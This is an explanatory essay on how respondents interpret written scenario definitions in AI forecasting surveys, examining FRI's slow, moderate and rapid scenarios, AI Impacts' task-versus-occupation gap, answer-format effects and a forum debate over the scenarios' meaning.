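# How Respondents Interpret Written Scenario Definitions in AI Forecasting Surveys

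## What is a scenario definition, and what must readers share for it to work?

A scenario definition is a written description of a possible future that a survey gives its respondents. Researchers who study expectations about artificial intelligence (AI) rely on these descriptions because AI progress, unlike inflation, has no agreed unit. They write a paragraph or a page about what AI systems can do at some future date, then ask people how likely that future is or what would follow from it. The answers are comparable only if respondents picture roughly the same world.

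The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organisation that runs forecasting surveys, has used the same three scenarios since June 2025, describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The rapid scenario, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues printed in full in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes the clause "Autonomous researchers can collapse years-long research timelines into days, weeks, or months". One reader may take this to cover research in general, including work that now takes years because doctors must follow patients or engineers must build a pilot plant. Another may take it to cover only projects in which the time goes on thinking, coding and simulation, and assume that drug trials still take as long as they do now. Both readings are possible because "research timelines" can mean all of them, most of them or just some. The sentence also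 mentions "bespoke cancer cures", which favours the wider reading a little, though an AI system could design a cure in a week that doctors then test for years. The two readers may well give different forecasts of US economic growth in the rapid scenario, even if they agree completely about what any given level of AI would do to the economy.

### Unconditional and conditional forecasts

An unconditional forecast takes into account everything the respondent believes could affect the outcome, including the chance that AI stalls and the chance of a recession. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated scenario or event occurs. A respondent who thinks rapid AI progress has a 1% chance can still forecast what would happen if it occurred.

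The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes both unconditional and conditional forecasts of how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian. Two of them, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. In the unconditional forecast, the median expert expected the number to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it would reach four or more.

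Simple arithmetic connects the two kinds of forecast. If a respondent's scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap, the average outcome the respondent expects is a weighted sum:

expected outcome = P(slow) × outcome if slow + P(moderate) × outcome if moderate + P(rapid) × outcome if rapid

Take two imaginary economists who both expect the economy to grow by 3% a year, and for simplicity put slow and moderate progress together. One of them gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects growth of 4% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3). The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 12% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't (0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3). Their unconditional forecasts are identical, and they disagree about nearly everything: how fast AI will advance, and how much an advanced AI would matter. (The sum is exact for averages. Surveys usually collect medians,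 for which the rule is looser: the unconditional median has to lie somewhere between the lowest and the highest conditional median.)

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that any forecast of AI's economic effects is a joint forecast, partly about what AI systems will be able to do and partly about how they will spread through the economy. They asked respondents for the probability of each scenario and then for the economic outcome if it occurred, hoping to separate disagreement about capabilities from disagreement about effects. This separation is the main reason for conditioning on scenarios, and it works only if all respondents understand each scenario the same way.

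Researchers can also compare two conditional forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median forecasts for US life expectancy in 2100 were 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Each gap depends on two scenario descriptions, so misreading either one can change the gap.

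### The two surveys

The forecasts about authoritarian states and disease come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in June 2025 and plans to run monthly for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one survey in the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have a documented record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in geopolitical tournaments. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, and respondents explain each forecast in a written rationale. The median expert took 44 minutes.

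FRI introduced the three scenarios in LEAP's first wave. Respondents forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched AI progress. This wording has its own difficulties. In later waves, including the ninth (May 19 to June 10, 2026) and the tenth (June 16 to July 7, 2026), respondents made forecasts conditional on each scenario.

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, much longer than a LEAP wave. Respondents gave a probability for each of the three scenarios, then forecast economic growth, productivity, labour force participation, the concentration of wealth and other quantities for 2030 and 2050, both unconditionally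 and under each scenario. They also forecast the effects of six policies.

### What the three scenarios contain

Each scenario is several paragraphs long and gives a capability profile, which describes what AI can do in each domain instead of assigning one overall level. The table summarizes the scenarios.

| Domain | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's; breakthroughs still come from human-run labs | Autonomous labs with human assistants make quick but incremental advances | Autonomous researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months |
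| Software | Roughly half of freelance jobs that take an experienced human eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer or Booker Prize standard |
| Planning and management | Emails, grocery orders, bookings for a family holiday | Last-minute rebooking; business projects lasting several days | Contract negotiation; running a publishing house or film studio as well as a highly competent CEO |
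| Household tasks | Robots make coffee and handle the dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do these chores in any US home, at human speed and without help | Robots work in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix plumbing faults they meet on the way |
| Factory robots | Repetitive precision work | Different tasks without extensive reprogramming | The full range of work that needs the highest dexterity |
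| Driving | No car has full (level 5) autonomy | Robo-taxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robo-taxis also go off-road and are "99.9% safer" than human-driven cars |

Each row uses a different kind of measure. Software is measured by job length in hours and days, writing by literary prizes, and driving by an engineering standard, level 5, which means that a car can drive itself anywhere in its region, in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage. The steps between scenarios are also uneven. From slow to moderate, the software jobs get about five times longer and the success rate rises from half to almost all. From moderate to rapid, the measure changes from job length to a comparison with every freelancer. There are also gaps between the descriptions. An AI system that can do nine in ten of all two-day jobs clearly exceeds the slow description but hasn't yet reached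 the moderate one.

Short summaries of the scenarios are no substitute for the full text, since even the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) own summaries differ. In the abstract of the economic paper, AI in the rapid scenario surpasses humans on "many" cognitive and physical tasks. In the introduction, it surpasses them on "most". In its account of the ninth LEAP wave, FRI describes AI that can "match or surpass the best humans" across such tasks. Surpassing people in general at many tasks is much easier than matching the best people at all of them. The respondents had the full text, but someone who reads their forecasts in a news story probably has only a summary.

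### The instructions attached to them

FRI gave respondents several rules for reading the scenarios, and these do as much as the descriptions to fix what counts.

The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, not how widely people adopt them. A world can still count as rapid progress if regulation, social norms or slow integration keep a capable system out of use. This rule is essential for the economic survey because adoption is a large part of what respondents had to forecast. The scenario text doesn't follow it consistently, though. In the slow scenario, "Writers enjoy a small productivity boost", and scientific breakthroughs remain "almost entirely the result of human-run labs and grant cycles". A productivity boost comes from using a tool, so when respondents forecast productivity growth in the slow scenario, its definition already contains a small part of the answer.

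A capability counts only if its computing cost does not exceed the salary of a suitable human professional in 2025 "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". That could mean the time the human needs or the time the AI takes. Suppose a professional earns $80 an hour and needs eight hours for a job that an AI system finishes in six minutes. The AI may cost $640 if the limit is based on the human's time, but only $8 if it is based on the AI's time, as the grammar suggests. FRI probably meant the first reading, since the second would penalise a system for being fast, but respondents have to work that out themselves.

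The AI must also be reliable. FRI warned that the meaning of this depends on context, but said the usual standard is that AI does the task at least as reliably as the humans who do it professionally. LEAP's version of this sentence ends with the words "in 2025", which the economic survey's version omits. Without the date, the standard could rise as AI improves, because many professionals may be checking their work with AI by 2030. Karger and colleagues' paper describes the standard as that of humans "today", which agrees with LEAP's wording, but respondents to the economic survey had to infer that the standard was today's humans, perhaps from the date in the cost rule.

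Finally, FRI allowed for uneven progress. Respondents might expect slow progress in one domain and rapid progress in another, and should then pick the scenario that fits best "in sum", even if none fits exactly. This also covers futures that fall into gaps in the table, since one scenario will still be the closest. But FRI didn't say how much weight to give each domain. If AI in 2030 writes better software than any freelancer but no robot can empty a dishwasher without help, a respondent who cares mainly about research and software might call that rapid, while one who counts matching rows in the table might call it moderate. The economic survey included a separate question in which respondents spread 100 points over research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics according to their importance for the economy. That question was meant to find out whether respondents thought some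 of these mattered more than others, not to tell them how to choose a scenario.

### From reading to answering

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four steps, following the psychologist Roger Tourangeau. The respondent has to understand the question (comprehension), remember relevant information (recall), combine it into an estimate (judgment), and fit that estimate to the answer format (response).

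A respondent who must give a probability for the rapid scenario goes through comprehension, recall, judgment and response. Comprehension means reading the three descriptions and the rules and forming an idea of which futures would count as rapid. Recall depends on that idea, so the respondent will think of robots if they understood the scenario as chiefly about robots, or of laboratories if the paragraph on research struck them. In the judgment step, they weigh all this and arrive at, say, one chance in seven. Response means entering percentages in three boxes that must add up to 100%. The respondent may round one in seven to 15%, or enter 10% if they feel that 15% would make them seem excitable.

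Researchers see a respondent's forecast and any rationale given, but not the steps that led to the forecast. Suppose two respondents both give the rapid scenario a 20% chance. One thinks AI must meet the description in every domain. The other thinks most domains are enough, and would give only a 5% chance to AI meeting it in every domain. Their answers match in the results even though their expectations differ. Two respondents with the same expectations would likewise appear to disagree if they interpreted the definition differently.

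A scenario definition can work even if readers picture some of its details differently. The rapid scenario, for example, also includes AI that can make a Grammy-winning album, but whether AI can do this will hardly affect a forecast of labour force participation. When a question asks how likely a scenario is, readers need to roughly agree on which futures count as that scenario.

For a conditional forecast, readers must share more than a view of which futures count as rapid progress. AI only just fits the description in some of those futures and goes far beyond it in others, and a respondent who forecasts growth "given rapid progress" averages over all of them according to how likely each one seems. Two people who agree on which futures count may therefore still have very different AI systems in mind, and part of their disagreement about growth will then be a disagreement about capabilities.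 Researchers condition on scenarios to remove that disagreement, but a scenario does so only to the extent that its description is narrow in the respects that matter for the outcome.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and omission

Murphy and colleagues warn that if forecasters interpret an unclear question differently, each can later claim to have been more accurate. They wrote detailed resolution criteria, the rules for deciding afterwards whether a forecast event happened, but still had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many respondents misinterpreted it. Readers can interpret a scenario definition differently for three reasons.

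A phrase is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. In the rapid scenario, robo-taxis are, on average, "99.9% safer" than cars with human drivers. Most readers will probably take this to mean 99.9% fewer crashes. If human drivers crash, say, once every 500,000 miles, the robo-taxi then crashes once every 500 million. But "99.9% safer" can also mean that a measure of safety, such as the distance between crashes, is 99.9% higher, in which case the robo-taxi crashes about once every million miles. The two figures differ by a factor of about 500. Respondents could easily say which meaning they had in mind, and FRI could remove the ambiguity by writing "one crash for every thousand".

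A vague phrase, unlike an ambiguous one, has a single meaning, but that meaning has no sharp boundary. In the slow scenario, AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems". Everyone knows what "rarely" means, but it is unclear whether the word still applies if AI produces ten such solutions a year across all of science, or a thousand. Asking respondents what they meant helps less here than with an ambiguous phrase, because many of them won't have had a number in mind. An author can set a cut-off of, say, 100 solutions a year, but nobody would believe that the 101st takes the world out of the slow scenario.

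Some omissions from a scenario are deliberate. The FRI scenarios leave out adoption so that respondents will forecast it. Other omissions leave respondents to supply part of the condition themselves. Each FRI scenario describes the end of 2030 but not how AI got there. The economic survey, however, asked about average growth from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, a period that ends almost a year before the date the scenario describes. If the rapid scenario's capabilities build up steadily from 2026, they have several years to affect growth in that period. If they arrive in the autumn of 2030, they can hardly affect it, except through investment and hiring by firms that expect them. Both histories fit the rapid scenario, so a respondent has to assume one of them, or some mixture, before giving a number.

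## How much do forecasts move when the description is reworded?

Researchers can test whether wording matters by randomly assigning respondents to read different descriptions of roughly the same future, then comparing their forecasts. In a large sample, randomly assigned groups should hold similar beliefs on average, so a big gap between their forecasts must come from the descriptions. The main experiments of this kind on AI are part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

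The newest wave dates from December 2024 and is reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, as Benjamin Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. This 28-year miss is a measure of accuracy, but measuring the effect of wording requires comparing versions of a question. In the 2023 wave, the difference between versions was very large.

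### All tasks and all occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who took the survey in October 2023. The survey asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything. A random part of the sample answered about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which covers all tasks, and another part answered about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which covers all occupations. The HLMI forecasts come from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecasts from 774.

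The survey defines HLMI as arriving once "unaided machines can accomplish every task" to a higher standard than human workers and at a lower cost. FAOL arrives once all occupations are fully automatable, meaning that for each one "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The FAOL definition adds that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people. Respondents to both versions had to ignore anything at which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both versions also say "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as automatable even if no employer has automated it.

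Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The table shows the year when the average curve reaches 50%. People often call these years medians, although they are not the middle respondent's answer.

| Year of the survey | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
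| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast for all tasks moved one year earlier, and the forecast for all occupations moved 28 years later. If both wordings describe the same event, researchers became slightly more optimistic and much more pessimistic about it over the same six years. (Some of this may be noise, as the 2022 wave had only 738 respondents.)

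The gap is puzzling because automating every task seems to imply automating every occupation. A machine that can do everything a surgeon does, including deciding what to do next, can do a surgeon's job. Many tasks, on the other hand, belong to no occupation at all. So for any year *t*, a consistent forecaster should have:

P(all occupations automatable by *t*) ≥ P(all tasks automatable by *t*)

The 50% year for occupations should then be the same as the one for tasks, or earlier. Instead it is about 70 years later.

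The gap between wordings also appears in the unprocessed answers, so curve-fitting did not create it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers from the 2023 wave before any processing. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until the probability reached a given level, and half estimated the probability for a given number of years.

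| Question | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

These figures are medians. Means would be useless here. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, so a few respondents must have entered enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never".

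### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. The literal definitions do little to explain it. The FAOL definition even calls an occupation a "task". FAOL requires only that machines "could be built" for any occupation, while HLMI requires machines that "can accomplish" every task. If engineers know how to build a robot plumber but nobody has built one, that fits the FAOL wording better than the HLMI wording. This difference should make the occupation forecasts earlier, but they are later.

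One can reply that tasks and occupations need not be equivalent, and Grace and colleagues allow that respondents may see them as less closely connected than the argument assumes. To many people a task is something short with a clear end, like drafting a contract or reading a scan. A lawyer also has to remember what a client said in March, notice that two cases conflict, and know when to leave a matter alone. A respondent who doesn't count these as tasks can consistently expect machines to do every task well before they can do every job. (An appeal to small errors piling up over a long job would not work. If machines are better than people at every step, their errors pile up more slowly than people's do.)

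This reply probably accounts for some of the gap, but 70 years is a lot to explain this way. Once HLMI exists, machines are better than people at every task in AI research and robotics, so they could work on whatever is still missing. Respondents seem to have thought so too. In another part of the survey, they gave a median 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions 30 years after HLMI. Combined with the median 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years, this implies an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) of such AI within 50 years. Yet the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was 10%, even though FAOL requires much less. Multiplying medians from different questions is rough, but the 18% leaves out every future in which HLMI takes more than 20 years, so the true conflict is probably larger.

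Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of adoption, which depends on employers, unions, licences and whether customers prefer to talk to a person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of the survey's instruction. If specialists can make this mistake in a review, so could respondents with 15 minutes for a whole survey. The review may have relied on a summary such as AI Impacts' page about the 2023 wave, which defines both terms in a line each and omits the words about feasibility and adoption, although respondents did see those words.

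The survey's answers about retail salespeople are also some evidence against adoption as the main cause. Among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, the median chance that this occupation would be fully automatable by 2043 was 50%. Most respondents who named a year themselves gave one before 2043. Shops could easily keep human staff for decades after machines can do the work, so if the word "occupation" generally made respondents forecast adoption, these dates should have been late too. The very late dates appear when the question is about *all* occupations.

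That fits a different explanation, which is that respondents reach the two answers in different ways. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable and give a date for it. Someone who has just answered judges and 2120 cannot consistently give an earlier date for FAOL. The HLMI group did not do this exercise, so they could picture a generally clever machine and estimate when it would arrive without searching for the hardest thing it would have to do.

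Two other results support this. The survey asked researchers what fraction of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. If a researcher has worked for ten years and thinks the field covered a third of the distance in that time, the field would need another twenty years at the same speed. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. People answering about "every task" may be extrapolating from their own field in a similar way. In the December 2024 wave, researchers expected one unsolved maths problem to be solved in about 2054, seven years later than the 2023 forecast for every task. Different people gave those answers, more than a year apart, but asking about one hard problem can apparently produce a later date than asking about every task.

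Unlike the FAOL question, the HLMI question also assumes that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but this can't explain much of the gap. If the 30% and 2% chances within 20 years differed only because the FAOL group allowed for wars and collapses, respondents would have to think such a disruption about 93% likely in that time, even assuming that any disruption would stop automation completely.

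The preceding questions seem the most likely explanation for most of the gap, but AI Impacts also changed the unit and the stated assumption, so the experiment measures the combined effect of all three. A cleaner design would have four groups. Some of the people asked about tasks would first name a task that machines will master late, and some of those asked about occupations would go straight to the main question. If the gap shrank when the preceding questions matched, those questions would explain the reduction. A fuller definition of feasibility would test the adoption explanation. The survey already has one for its shorter list of 39 AI tasks, where "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced labs could do the task in less than a year if it chose to.

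### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey's second random split changed only the form of the answer and kept the definitions the same. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents gave the number of years until the chance of an event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance of the event within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for FAOL). Each person had the same version throughout.

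The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions ask for points on the same curve, so someone who would put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years. But the median respondent in the fixed-years group answered 30% for 20 years and gave 50% only for 40 years. The curves Grace and colleagues fitted reach 50% at 17 years for the fixed-probabilities group and 34 years for the fixed-years group. The fixed-years version also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

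So the forecast number of years until HLMI can double with the form of the answer, even when every respondent reads the same definition. This effect probably arises in the judgment or response step of answering, since the groups have no obvious reason to understand HLMI differently. The gap between tasks and occupations (20 against 70 years for a 50% chance) is larger than the gap between answer forms (20 against 40), but its size alone doesn't prove that the two groups imagined different machines.

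AI Impacts fits a curve to each respondent's answers so that it can combine answers given as years with answers given as probabilities into one forecast for each milestone. It uses the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so generally can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski found that the fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of respondents. One person gave a 90% chance at 150 years, but their fitted curve had a 99.98% chance at that date. However, using curves that do pass through all three points barely changed the overall forecast.

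The method of averaging matters more. Respondents' probabilities for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 form two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so the average describes hardly anyone's view. If four in ten respondents are sure an event will happen by 2060 and the other six are sure it won't happen before 2150, the average stays at 40% from 2060 to 2150, and the 50% date falls after 2150. In the survey data, the average curve for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The clusters could come from two readings of "all occupations", or from different opinions about AI among respondents who read the phrase the same way.

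Adamczewski prefers the median curve and combines the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance of automating "all tasks or occupations" by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The case for a single forecast is partly practical. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. AI Impacts had done something similar in *2022 ai expert survey results*, its announcement of the 2022 wave, where it gave a headline forecast for HLMI and admitted that this "biasedly" excludes the FAOL data.

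Combining the two answer forms is easy to defend because they concern one event with one definition, but combining tasks with occupations assumes that those are also one event, which is disputed. No respondent forecast the date of "all tasks or occupations", and the combined date of 2073 depends on weighting the groups equally. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable", but replies that useful results need some aggregation and that earlier analyses had already merged the two answer forms. Those points are fair, but a reader learns more from seeing both 2047 and 2116 than from a date between them, because the gap shows how much the forecast depends on the question.

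### Older definitions of human-level AI

Definitions have also changed between surveys. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, and their questionnaire appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later posting of their paper. They also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts kept the term but made the standard far harder to meet, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The older questionnaire also includes the assumption that scientific activity continues.

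A machine that did 60% of professions as well as an average person, and the rest very badly, would count as HLMI under Müller and Bostrom's definition but not under AI Impacts'. A chart that joins their results into one line would therefore show a later date after the change of definition even if no researcher had changed their mind. The 2026 review defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by "most economically valuable work", which is closer to Müller and Bostrom's standard, and LEAP has its own definition of AGI. Comparisons between these surveys are weaker evidence about wording than the AI Impacts experiments, because the respondents and the state of AI changed along with the wording.

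### The same event on a different scale

The largest change in this literature came from an experiment that FRI reported in 2023. When people gave the probability of human extinction as a percentage, the median was 5%. Another group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower.

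In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its survey methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that the format effect undermines the 5% that AI researchers typically give for extinction or something similarly bad. A respondent who meant 0.0001% but felt they had to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so rounding is unlikely to explain an answer of 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, which few people would enter if they thought the risk was close to zero. Grace adds that the effect had been seen only once, and that the odds format might not produce the more reliable answers. These are good reasons to hesitate before replacing 5% with 1 in 15 million, though they don't explain why the format changed the median so much.

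Whichever number is better, the experiment doesn't test how people read scenarios. Extinction meant the same thing in both groups. FRI changed the scale and supplied examples, which can change the number someone gives for "very unlikely" without changing what they imagine. The factor of 750,000 is therefore not evidence that respondents picture different futures when they read about rapid AI progress.

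By contrast, answers to AI Impacts' own questions about extinction changed little with the wording. In 2023 the survey randomly assigned respondents one of three versions, which asked for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", that human inability to control AI would cause it, or that AI advances would cause it within 100 years. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. A separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" had a median of 5%. But AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear what respondents had in mind, or how much of their probability was for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other risks, and Grace suspects that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

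Similar answers to different wordings don't prove that respondents interpreted the scenario the same way. The medians can match exactly even if half of each group thinks of everyone dying and the other half thinks of people losing control of their governments to machines. A split sample shows how far a change of wording moves the group's answers, but it can't show what any one respondent pictured, because each person sees only one version and gives only a number. To find that out, researchers have to ask respondents directly. While developing its questions, AI Impacts had test respondents talk aloud about what they thought each one meant.

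## Do experts read "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress the same way?

The evidence on how experts read the three FRI scenarios comes mostly from the rationales they wrote and from a public argument that began in November 2025. Only a handful of people took part in the argument, but it shows that people can interpret the same text very differently.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard objected that the slow scenario describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", so respondents who expected AI to stall had no option that described their view. In Bouchard's reading, AI in this scenario largely automates research assistance, software engineering, customer service, songwriting and travel planning, and occasionally solves a difficult problem in a new way.

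Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied to Bouchard that some respondents thought the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. One panellist went further and wrote in a rationale that "Moderate sounds completely achievable even today with proper integration of the latest technologies". The same panellist was "less sure of the robot part", which is a big exception because the moderate scenario includes robots that can wash dishes at human speed in any US home and robo-taxis that can go wherever a human can drive.

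Bouchard gave no probability for the slow scenario, but put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000 and the chance of the rapid scenario at under 1 in 100,000. Bouchard first made the rapid-scenario forecast without seeing the sentence in FRI's instructions saying that the scenarios describe capability, not adoption, and so pictured superhuman AI already in wide use.

For software, at least, neither extreme reading fits, because AI in 2025 seems to have been short of the slow scenario's software clause, but not very far short. The economic survey by Karger and colleagues included a quiz question about METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human professional. The best result in August 2025 came from OpenAI's GPT-5, which completed tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes about half the time. The slow scenario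 requires AI to handle about half of freelance jobs that take eight hours, or three and a half times as long. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks are not freelance jobs.

### How one list supports both readings

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI that year, told Bouchard that most of the slow scenario's capabilities seemed "pretty close to what we already have in 2025". Tereick took the scenario to mean that AI can do some tasks in the jobs it mentions, without fully replacing the people who hold them.

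Bouchard suggested that readers differ so much because they interpret a scenario's examples differently. A scenario lists a few things AI can do, such as make a good song or load a dishwasher. Some readers assume that AI can do those things and little else, so they take the slow scenario to describe a collection of useful products. Others take the examples as samples of a much larger set, so that an AI system able to do five listed things can probably do a thousand more. To them, the slow scenario describes a general-purpose mind. FRI's text allows both readings, although its opening description of AI as "a capable assisting technology for humans" fits the first better.

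Readers also change the wording when they retell a scenario. Toby Crisford, another commenter, found it "crazy" that anyone could think AI had reached the slow scenario, and listed what that would take. Crisford's list requires AI to do any task that a competent human assistant could finish within an hour, but the scenario limits this to well-scoped tasks, in a sentence about drafting emails, ordering groceries and collating news. The list also requires AI to write "hit songs", while the scenario requires a song that listeners judge to be as good as one from a major record label, and many major-label songs are not hits. Both changes make the scenario harder to reach. Tereick's summary makes it easier to reach, because a freelance software job is a whole piece of work that a client pays for, and AI that handles half of those jobs does replace the freelancer in that half.

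The word "AGI" adds to the confusion. Bouchard defines it as a system that learns from as few examples as a human does, copes with new problems as flexibly and is at least as reliable. The slow scenario includes a standard of reliability but nothing about how AI learns. An AI system trained on millions of examples could therefore satisfy the whole scenario and still fail Bouchard's definition. Even someone who shares Bouchard's doubts about AGI can't apply the estimate of under 1 in 1,000 to the slow scenario.

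Bouchard came to much the same conclusion about the exchange, writing that "people tend to imagine quite different things based on the same description". Bouchard didn't blame FRI for this and didn't expect to write less ambiguous scenarios than FRI had.

### The case that most readings are close

People who argue about a survey on a forum are unlikely to be typical of those who answer it. Murphy warned against reading too much into the extremes of any noisy measurement. The rationales in the economic survey suggest that most respondents interpreted the scenarios more similarly than Bouchard and Tereick did. Karger and colleagues conclude from these rationales that respondents had "a broadly similar understanding of what each scenario entailed". Some respondents departed from the text, but they "most commonly assumed faster cognitive AI progress and slower robotics progress". The LEAP panellist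 who was less sure about robots fits this pattern.

Karger and colleagues give no count with this finding. It could describe one respondent in twenty or one in two, and they don't say how much slower the robots were. Their paper does print 36 example rationales, and a few of these show which parts of a scenario the writer had in mind:

- One economist thought the moderate scenario would squeeze white-collar careers "even without full robotics". For this writer, the economically important part of the rapid scenario was AI's ability to solve problems and act on its own.
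- Another economist expected the main gains in the rapid scenario to come from robots, which would bring manufacturing back to the United States and make personal care cheaper.
- A third noticed the robo-taxis in the moderate scenario and expected them to help parents, older people and people with disabilities to stay in work. The same economist then described the rapid scenario through office jobs, such as software engineering, customer service and bookkeeping.

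These economists clearly differ about which capabilities matter for the economy. It is harder to tell whether they also picture different capabilities, because someone who doesn't mention robots may still have had them in mind. People who badly misread a scenario are also unlikely to appear among the examples, because an AI tool ranked the rationales partly on comprehension and the paper prints the highest-scoring ones.

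Even if respondents who depart from the text all do so in the same direction, the panel may not be forecasting a single scenario. If every respondent assumed that robotics would advance more slowly than the rapid scenario says, they would all be forecasting the same scenario, although not the one FRI described. If half of them did, the panel's "rapid" forecasts would combine two scenarios, one in which robots can fix plumbing anywhere on Earth and another in which they pose little threat to plumbers' jobs. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two respondents who assume rapid progress may have different capability profiles in mind, but they believe this had a limited effect on their results.

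The employment forecasts suggest indirectly that economists did not ignore the robots in the rapid scenario. In that scenario, the median economist expected skilled trade and industrial jobs to make up 8% of the labour force in 2050, compared with 11% in the unconditional forecast. The share of business and analytical jobs changed less, from 22% to 20% or 21%. An economist who imagined advanced software but much less capable robots would presumably have expected the share of office jobs to fall more than that of factory jobs.

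On the other hand, they expected care and service jobs to make up 57% of the labour force with rapid progress, compared with 52.5% in the unconditional forecast, even though the scenario's robots can work in any home in the world. Perhaps they think people will still want human carers, or perhaps they pictured less capable robots. The forecasts are also for 2050, twenty years after the date of the scenario, and robots could have improved by then anyway. The employment shares show that not everyone skipped the paragraph on robots, but they don't show much more.

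### Different views of what AI can do now

The names "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" describe speeds of progress, but each scenario's text describes a level of AI capability. Readers infer the speed by comparing that level with today's AI. Experts disagree about how capable today's AI is, so they may infer different speeds from the same scenario.

Suppose two panellists in 2025 both gave the slow scenario a 30% chance. One thought AI had already reached the level it described, so their 30% was the probability of about five years of near-standstill. The other thought the scenario was close to AGI, so they were giving 30% to a technological revolution. Their answers would look identical in the results.

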